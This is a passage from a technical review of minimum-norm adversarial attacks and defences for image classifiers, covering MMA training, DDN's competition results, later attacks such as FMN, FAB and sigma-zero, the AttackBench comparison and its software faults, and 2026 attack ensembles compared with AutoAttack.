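The other main use of nearest adversarial examples in training is max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, developed at the same time as DDN. Their "margin" is the distance $d_\theta(x)$ from an image to the decision boundary, not the logit margin. They try to increase this distance directly:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{\text{correct}} \max\left(0,\, d_{\max} - d_\theta(x)\right) + \beta \sum_{\text{wrong}} L_\theta(x, y).$$

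The first sum covers the correctly classified images and increases each one's distance until it reaches a threshold, $d_{\max}$. The second is an ordinary classification loss on the misclassified images, weighted by $\beta$.

The difficulty is that $d_\theta(x)$ is the answer to a minimum-norm problem whose constraint depends on the weights. Ding and colleagues prove that the trainer only needs the nearest adversarial example. In L2, and under some smoothness conditions, their result amounts to

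$$\nabla_\theta\, d_\theta(x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, m(x+\delta^*)}{\|\nabla_x\, m(x+\delta^*)\|_2}.$$

The formula in the paper lacks a minus sign, but the training algorithm moves the weights in the right direction. Any small change to the weights that raises the logit margin at the nearest adversarial example also moves the boundary away from the image. For example, if the two-pixel model's logit margin rises by 1 everywhere, the boundary's distance from the image grows by 1/22.36, from 0.179 to 0.224. Rony and colleagues had conceded that DDN training lacked the theoretical guarantees of Mądry and colleagues' method, and this theorem supplies some of the missing theory.

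It also explains how training with a fixed budget can fail. Suppose an image's nearest error is 0.1 away and the budget is 0.5. An update can lower the loss at 0.5 by making the model less confident in the wrong class there, yet still move the boundary closer to the image, from 0.1 to 0.08. Ding and colleagues show that fixed-budget training raises a lower bound on the distance when the budget is smaller than the distance, but only a less useful upper bound when the budget is larger.

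To test this, they trained CIFAR-10 models in L2 and used 1,000 iterations of DDN to track how far 500 training images were from the decision boundary. By the end, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary in a model trained with PGD at a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4% in an MMA model with a threshold of 3. This supports the theory, but 2.5 is five times the usual test limit, and PGD training with a smaller budget would probably have left fewer images so close to the boundary.

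For MMA training, Ding and colleagues used PGD followed by a binary search along the direction it had found, starting each image's search from its distance in the previous epoch. They note that DDN could replace this procedure in L2. They also gave clean images a third of the weight in the loss. Without this, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD worked poorly. One model trained without clean images scored 53.7% against PGD, but only 46.3% once they added adversarial examples made on other models. Including clean images cut this 7.4-point gap to 3.0 points.

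These are some of their CIFAR-10 results in L-infinity, where DDN doesn't apply:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust at 8/255 | Robust at 16/255 | Robust at 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD, budget 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD, budget 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| PGD, budget rising to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
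| MMA, threshold 12/255 | 88.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, threshold 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

PGD training with a budget of 24/255 failed completely: the model did no better than guessing, which gets 10% with ten classes. Raising the budget gradually over the first 50 epochs fixed this, as the theory predicts, because the budget then starts out smaller than most training examples' distances to the decision boundary. MMA training is much less sensitive to a badly chosen setting, and even an unrealistic threshold of 32/255 gave a usable model.

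At the standard budget of 8/255, however, MMA trailed TRADES by almost six points. TRADES is a 2019 method that penalizes a model for changing its predictions within the budget. MMA led only at budgets of 16/255 and above, by less than two points.

Ding and colleagues also trained models with PGD in L2, a comparison missing from the DDN paper. On MNIST, MMA training reached a robust accuracy of about 40% at an L2 size of 3, while PGD training reached 44.5% with some loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, PGD-trained models did well on average across budgets only if they lost a lot of clean accuracy. In the same tests, Rony and colleagues' published models performed much like MMA models with a fairly low threshold. Training on the nearest errors therefore seems to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy without raising the maximum robustness a model can reach.

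### The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge

DDN and DDN training were also tested publicly in a competition at NIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules and the winning entries. The images came from 200 classes and measured 64 by 64 pixels. An attack received only the model's predicted class and was allowed 1,000 queries per image. An attack's score was its median L2 distance on the five strongest models, and a defence's score was the median distance that the five strongest attacks needed.

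DDN can't run under these rules because it needs gradients. Rony and Hafemann therefore ran it on 11 surrogate models of their own, four of them DDN-trained, and kept only the direction of each perturbation. They did the same with a one-step gradient attack. For each direction, they increased the perturbation's size until the target model made an error, then narrowed down the size with a binary search. Finally, they refined the best result with the Boundary Attack.

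This entry won the untargeted track, which had 96 participants, and came third of 63 in the targeted track. In many targeted cases, it found no adversarial example and returned a training image of the target class.

Rony and Hafemann observed that perturbations from adversarially trained surrogates transferred better. They illustrate this only with the area around a single image. They also don't report how the attack would have scored without DDN or without the DDN-trained surrogates, so it's hard to tell how much either contributed. The general claim has some independent support, because the team that won the targeted track also relied on robust surrogates, though it trained them with TRADES.

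In the defence track, a DDN-trained network came third out of 352 participants. Rony and Hafemann trained an ImageNet-pretrained network with DDN for only nine epochs, with a maximum norm of 2. The winning entry combined three TRADES-trained networks, and the runner-up also combined three networks. Third place is therefore a good result for a single network with little adversarial training, but it doesn't show which training method is best.

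## How do the two compare with later attacks?

In a 2024 comparison of 102 attack implementations, DDN came first in L2 and BB finished close to last. BB's low rank seems to come more from a software problem than from the algorithm, because on most of the models BB almost never took a step along the boundary. Several newer attacks come close to DDN in L2, and others work in norms that DDN can't handle.

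### FMN: DDN for four norms

FMN, Pintor and colleagues' 2021 extension of DDN, also takes gradient steps of fixed length and controls the perturbation's size separately. Unlike DDN, it follows the gradient of the logit margin and replaces rescaling with a projection for each norm. The L2 projection shortens the whole perturbation, the L-infinity projection caps the change to each input value, the L1 projection shrinks every change by the same amount, and the L0 projection keeps only the largest changes.

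FMN also sets its own starting radius. Until it finds a misclassified input, it estimates the distance to the boundary with the straight-boundary formula, dividing the margin by a norm of the margin's gradient. After that, it raises or lowers the radius by a percentage, as DDN does, but the percentage shrinks during the run.

In the two-pixel model, the margin at the original input is 4 and its gradient is (−10, −20), so FMN's first radius is 4/20 = 0.2 in L1 and 4/30 = 0.133 in L-infinity. A first step of length 1 gives the perturbation (0.447, 0.894). The L1 projection changes this to (0, 0.2), and the L-infinity projection to (0.133, 0.133). These are the exact minimum perturbations, which DDN's rescaling can't reach. Both points lie on the boundary, so FMN still needs a slightly larger radius to cause an error. FMN takes many more steps on a real network.

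### FAB: following the boundary from the original image

Like DeepFool, Croce and Hein's FAB (2020) starts at the original image, treats the boundary as flat and moves towards the class that looks nearest. It then stays close to the boundary and gradually moves back towards the original, as BB does.

At each iteration, FAB finds the point on its estimate of the boundary nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original. It moves to a weighted average of the two, with at most 10% of the weight on the second, and overshoots by 5%. If the model misclassifies the resulting image, FAB records the perturbation and shortens it by 10% before continuing.

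In the two-pixel model, the minimum distance is 0.179. FAB's first iteration reaches a distance of 0.188, and the shortening reduces this to 0.169. The second iteration reaches 0.180, within about 0.5% of the minimum. Unlike BB, FAB needs no misclassified starting image. But it needs gradients for several classes, so it makes four or five backward passes for every forward pass.

### ALMA, the primal-dual attacks and sigma-zero

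ALMA (2021), which Rony also worked on, avoids C&W's main weakness, its search for a constant. It adjusts the weight on misclassification separately for each image during a single run. The weight rises while the model classifies the image correctly and falls once the model misclassifies it. ALMA uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool for constrained optimization that combines an adjustable weight on violating the constraint with an extra penalty. It can minimize L1, L2 and other distances that have a usable gradient.

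The primal-dual attacks, from the 2021 *PDPGD* paper, also adjust the weight as they run, alternating between a step that improves the perturbation and one that updates the weight. PDGD takes ordinary gradient steps and handles L2. PDPGD adds a proximal step, which reduces the norm directly and so works for norms that have no useful gradient. In L1, for example, this step shrinks every change by the same amount and sets the smallest to zero.

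Sigma-zero (2024) is an L0 attack. The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so sigma-zero replaces it with a smooth approximation:

$$\|\delta\|_0 \approx \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}.$$

With $\sigma$ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 of a pixel and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. Gradient descent can therefore push small changes towards zero. The attack also sets every change below a threshold to exactly zero. It raises the threshold when the model misclassifies the input and lowers it otherwise.

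### AutoAttack and APGD

AutoAttack runs two versions of APGD, then FAB, and then Square, which tries random changes and uses no gradients. It counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail within the chosen budget.

APGD is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. When progress stalls, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss, and the other uses the logit margin divided by another difference between logits, so the scale of the logits cancels out. A targeted variant, APGD-t, attacks several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

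### How AttackBench compares attacks

Papers that introduce attacks usually test them on different models from one another, with different software and different amounts of computation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues tried to remove these differences in *AttackBench* (2024, presented at AAAI 2025). They tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and, where available, the original code.

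Each implementation could use 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image, enough for 1,000 iterations of DDN. A wrapper around the model counted the passes and, once an attack reached the limit, returned correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack could finish without crashing but couldn't improve. The wrapper also stored the smallest successful perturbation, because some implementations return their last result even if an earlier one was better.

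All attacks were untargeted, and almost all ran with their default settings. To get distances from fixed-budget attacks, Cinà and colleagues ran each one at ten budgets per image, first doubling or halving the budget and then narrowing it with a binary search. The ten runs shared the same 2,000 passes.

The score compares two robustness curves: the attack's own, and one built from the smallest perturbation that any attack found for each image. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the budget at which the second curve reaches zero, $\rho$ the model's accuracy on clean images, and $A$ the area under a curve between 0 and $\varepsilon_0$. The optimality score is

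$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}.$$

An attack scores 100% if it matches the best result on every image and 0% if it never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$. Its final score is the average over all models.

Suppose three attacks, P, Q and R, find these distances for four images that the model classifies correctly:

| Image | P | Q | R | Smallest |
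|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Optimality | 94.4% | 77.8% | 88.9% | 100% |

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is 1, and each area is the average distance, with any distance above 1 counted as 1. P's area is (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.575, so its score is (1 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.55), or 94.4%.

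High scores are easy to overrate because a single hard image can raise them. If image 4 were so hard that all three attacks needed a distance of 4 to fool the model on it, $\varepsilon_0$ would be 4 and Q's score would jump from 77.8% to 96.3%, although its perturbations for images 1 and 3 would still be 50% too large. The score is also relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so none of them loses points for a smaller perturbation that they all miss.

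### DDN's results

Cinà and colleagues published separate L2 scores for five CIFAR-10 models. The first has no defence, and the second has a certified defence, with mathematical guarantees. The third uses confidence-calibrated training, a kind of adversarial training meant to carry over to unseen attacks. The fourth is a k-winners-take-all network, which masks its gradients, and the fifth combines adversarial training with extra generated images.

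| Attack | No defence | Certified | Confidence-calibrated | k-winners | Generated images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN without rounding | 98.0% | 88.7% | 98.0% | 83.2% | 96.6% | 92.9% |
| DDN with rounding | 93.3% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 83.2% | 96.3% | 88.5% |
| APGD | 97.9% | 81.1% | 96.6% | 92.8% | 96.0% | 92.9% |
| PDGD | 97.9% | 82.3% | 97.7% | 84.0% | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| FMN | 97.5% | 85.2% | 93.7% | 81.2% | 96.4% | 90.8% |
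| ALMA | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.5% | 37.6% | 98.4% | 76.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 86.1% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 95.6% | 75.4% |
| BB (Foolbox) | 26.5% | 40.9% | 78.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% | 30.9% |

(APGD is the original code, and the other attacks except BB are from Adversarial Library.)

DDN and APGD tied for first place, but DDN was faster on the last model, taking 278 seconds to APGD's 709. On four ImageNet models, DDN, which dates from 2018, led with 98.6%, followed by APGD-t with 98.1%.

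DDN does well mainly because it never fails badly. ALMA beats it on the undefended model and on the one trained with generated images, but does poorly on two others. FAB is competitive on every model except the k-winners-take-all network, whose jagged decision boundary also keeps DeepFool's scores around 1%.

The two DDN rows seem to show how much DDN loses by rounding its images to 256 levels, a question the 2018 and 2019 studies left open. AttackBench lists a version called DDN-NQ, presumably short for "no quantization", whose scores match those of Foolbox's DDN. Adversarial Library's plain DDN scores 15.6 points lower on the confidence-calibrated model and 4.7 points lower on the undefended one. Both models are easy to fool with very small perturbations, which rounding distorts the most. On the k-winners-take-all model, rounding makes no difference. For an evaluator who doesn't need images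 that fit in an ordinary 8-bit file, it therefore makes sense to turn rounding off.

The AttackBench team has a conflict of interest because it ranks some of its members' own attacks. Rony, DDN's first author, shares first authorship of AttackBench with Cinà, sigma-zero's first author, and the benchmark ranks sigma-zero first in L0 and DDN first in L2. FMN's first author, Pintor, is also on the team. However, APGD and the primal-dual attacks come from other groups and also rank near the top, and DDN's average is lowered by the k-winners-take-all model, on which it performs worst. I doubt that bias explains much of DDN's score, but its half-point lead over APGD-t on ImageNet is too small to mean much either way. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, again name sigma-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the strongest attacks, but they are summarizing the same experiments.

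DDN's main idea has also spread. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks in every norm normalize or project the gradient, so its original size doesn't determine the step size. Most also reduce the step size during the run.

### Why BB scored so badly

The scores for Foolbox's BB look terrible until one checks how many images it actually attacked. These are its L2 results in more detail:

| Model | Errors without any attack | BB's success rate | Backward passes per image |
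|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5.2% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Certified | 61.0% | 61.1% | 0 |
| Confidence-calibrated | 10.1% | 81.6% | 178 |
| k-winners | 34.5% | 34.6% | 0 |
| Generated images | 7.6% | 8.6% | 2 |

(The first column is the success rate of a broken APGD implementation in another library, TorchAttacks, which made one forward pass per image and then stopped. Its "successes" must be images that the model already got wrong.)

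On four of the five models, BB found adversarial examples for at most 1% of the images beyond those the model already misclassified. It used about 630 forward passes per image but computed almost no gradients, so it hardly ever began its walk along the boundary. The most likely cause is the default search for a misclassified starting image, which sometimes fails in Foolbox, but an error in how the benchmark called BB would produce the same results.

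The confidence-calibrated model gives a better idea of what the algorithm can do. BB fooled 71.5% of all images on that model, or about 80% of those the model had classified correctly. If BB had matched the best perturbation for every image it fooled, and the images it failed on were a random fifth, it would have scored about 80%. It actually scored 78.5%, so when it did get started, it probably found L2 perturbations close to the best in the benchmark. The same calculation for L-infinity gives 91%, and the actual score was 90.7%.

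Some of the published scores for failed attacks don't seem to follow the formula. An attack that fools almost no correctly classified images should score close to zero, yet BB got 26.5% on the undefended model, and the broken APGD got 66.2%. BB's L1 average also looks like a copying error, because the summary lists 38% for both BB's success rate and its optimality, but its scores on the five models average 24%. None of this affects attacks that succeeded on nearly every image, such as DDN.

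FMN, which needs no misclassified starting image, was much more dependable than BB in the other norms:

| Norm | FMN, average | BB, average | FMN, confidence-calibrated | BB, confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 90.4% | 24% | 94% | 66% |
| L-infinity | 90.4% | 32.0% | 95.1% | 90.7% |

The last two columns are the fairer comparison, because BB was able to start on most of those images. FMN's advantage there is small in L-infinity and large in L1. Cinà and colleagues didn't test BB in L0, but the 2021 study did, and FMN performed far better than BB on that study's interval-bound MNIST network. Sigma-zero has since outperformed FMN in L0, with 98.4% on CIFAR-10 compared with FMN's 85.3%.

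### Faults in the software

The other BB implementations did no better. The original code crashes if any image in the batch is still correctly classified after the search for starting points, and it has no scores in the results. The version in ART, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, made only 13 to 24 forward passes per image in L-infinity and found almost no adversarial examples. Its highest scores, around 60%, are on models where it never succeeded, so they seem to come from the same scoring problem.

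DDN had no reported faults, and its Foolbox and Adversarial Library versions agree when rounding is turned off. The two libraries' versions of FMN agree in L1 and L-infinity, but in L2 Adversarial Library's version averages 90.8% and Foolbox's only 54%. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashes during the projection step.

Small differences in settings can matter as much as bugs. In L1, the original APGD scores 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while ART's version scores 25.6%. Cinà and colleagues traced this to the number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts use up the 2,000 passes before the search reaches small budgets. On ImageNet, the original APGD scores only 36.2% in L2, compared with 95.9% for Adversarial Library's version, which uses a different loss by default. If a paper reports only "APGD", the attack it used could therefore be very strong or very weak.

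### Ensembles of minimum-norm attacks

No single attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so combining attacks should help. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed number of passes among several minimum-norm attacks. They built these ensembles of attacks using 17 models and tested them on 13 others.

The L2 pool contained DDN, FMN, ALMA, PDGD, PDPGD and APGD-min, a new version of APGD that adapts its radius to find a small perturbation in one run. Each attack could run for up to 500 steps, or 1,000 passes. All except DDN and ALMA could also restart from random points, and all could target any of the nine most likely wrong classes. The procedure started with an empty ensemble and, at each stage, gave more passes to the attack that raised the average optimality score the most per added pass.

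The resulting L2 ensemble with 12,000 passes per image uses 6,100 for PDGD, 3,000 for ALMA and 2,900 for APGD-min. It includes neither DDN nor FMN, and the smaller L2 ensembles, with 4,000 and 8,000 passes, also exclude both.

This doesn't mean that DDN is weak, because the procedure counts only what an attack adds to those already chosen. In the earlier example with four images, suppose P, Q and R all need the same amount of computation. The procedure picks P first because P has the highest score. Adding Q then raises the ensemble's score to 100%, because Q finds a smaller perturbation than P for image 2. Adding R instead would change nothing, although R alone scores 88.9% and Q only 77.8%. DDN may be like R, since the chosen attacks are also strong in L2 and probably find most of the same perturbations.

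DDN may also have been at a disadvantage. Scionis and colleagues used Adversarial Library's code with its default settings. If plain DDN in that library rounds by default, as the AttackBench results suggest, the pool contained the weaker version. They didn't report a run without rounding, so it's unclear whether DDN would have been selected with rounding turned off.

BB isn't in the pool, perhaps because of the choice of software. AttackBench's BB implementations came from Foolbox and ART rather than from Adversarial Library. FAB is missing too, so the study doesn't show whether adding an attack that follows the boundary would help. It might, because in Marro and Lombardi's earlier tests against exact distances, BB was often the most useful member of a group of attacks even when its own average was poor.

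### The ensembles against AutoAttack

AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one budget, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines to get a curve. They then compared the curves on the 13 test models. They also compared robust accuracy at the usual budget for each norm, where a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Norm | Ensemble at least as good over the whole curve, 4,000 passes | Same, 12,000 passes | At least as good at the usual budget, 12,000 passes | Average change in robust accuracy |
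|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 8 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | −0.6 points |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | −1.5 points |
| L-infinity | 9 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | +0.2 points |

The ensembles' clearest advantage is in L2, mostly on ImageNet, where they lower robust accuracy by an average of 2.9 points, compared with 0.7 points on CIFAR-10. At an L2 budget of 3, AutoAttack reduced one ImageNet model's accuracy to 20.3%, and the largest ensemble reduced it to 15.5%. In L-infinity, the norm that most defences train against, AutoAttack is still slightly better at the usual budget.

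The comparison over the whole curve slightly favours the ensembles. The top of the scale is the best result from the attack pool, and the procedure chose the ensembles to do well on that scale. AutoAttack also wasn't designed to produce curves. The comparison at the usual budget avoids both problems, and the L2 result still holds there.

The attacks also differ in how many passes they need. AutoAttack stops working on an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it needs few passes on a weak model and many on a robust one. In L2, at the usual perturbation budget, it averaged between 372 and 7,006 passes per image across the 13 test models. The smallest ensemble always uses 4,000, which is fewer than AutoAttack averaged on seven of the models, and it provides a whole robustness curve instead of one point.

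Scionis and colleagues suggest using the small ensemble to reject weak models early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes already lies below an older model's curve after 12,000, more passes can only lower the new curve further. Stopping there saves two thirds of the computation. But the comparison doesn't quite prove the new model is less robust, because a better attack might lower the older model's curve even more.

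The ensembles are also limited because every attack in the pool uses gradients, so a model that masks its gradients could cause them all to fail. AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square attack partly for such cases, and Scionis and colleagues list gradient-free attacks as a possible addition to future versions.

### Where people use these attacks today

DDN is available in Adversarial Library and Foolbox, and BB in Foolbox and ART. The 2026 ensemble study took its attack code from Adversarial Library, so the library is clearly still in use. That study and AttackBench use DDN as a standard L2 attack for comparison or as a candidate for a larger group. AttackBench also includes BB, but with the faults described above.

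Researchers who want an attack like DDN for norms other than L2 can use FMN. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses FMN and two other attacks to study how L1 perturbations spread over an image. L1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few pixel values, and the paper examines whether they still work if no value can change by more than a small cap.

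FMN suited this experiment because its projection is a separate step. Shirian and colleagues replaced the usual L1 projection with one that also enforces the cap, and left the rest of the attack unchanged. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an L1 budget of 20, FMN's success rate fell only from 89.7% to 88.8% when they capped each change at 8/255. The largest change in a typical perturbation shrank by 84%. Across their tests, enforcing the cap during the attack gave success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than clipping a finished perturbation.
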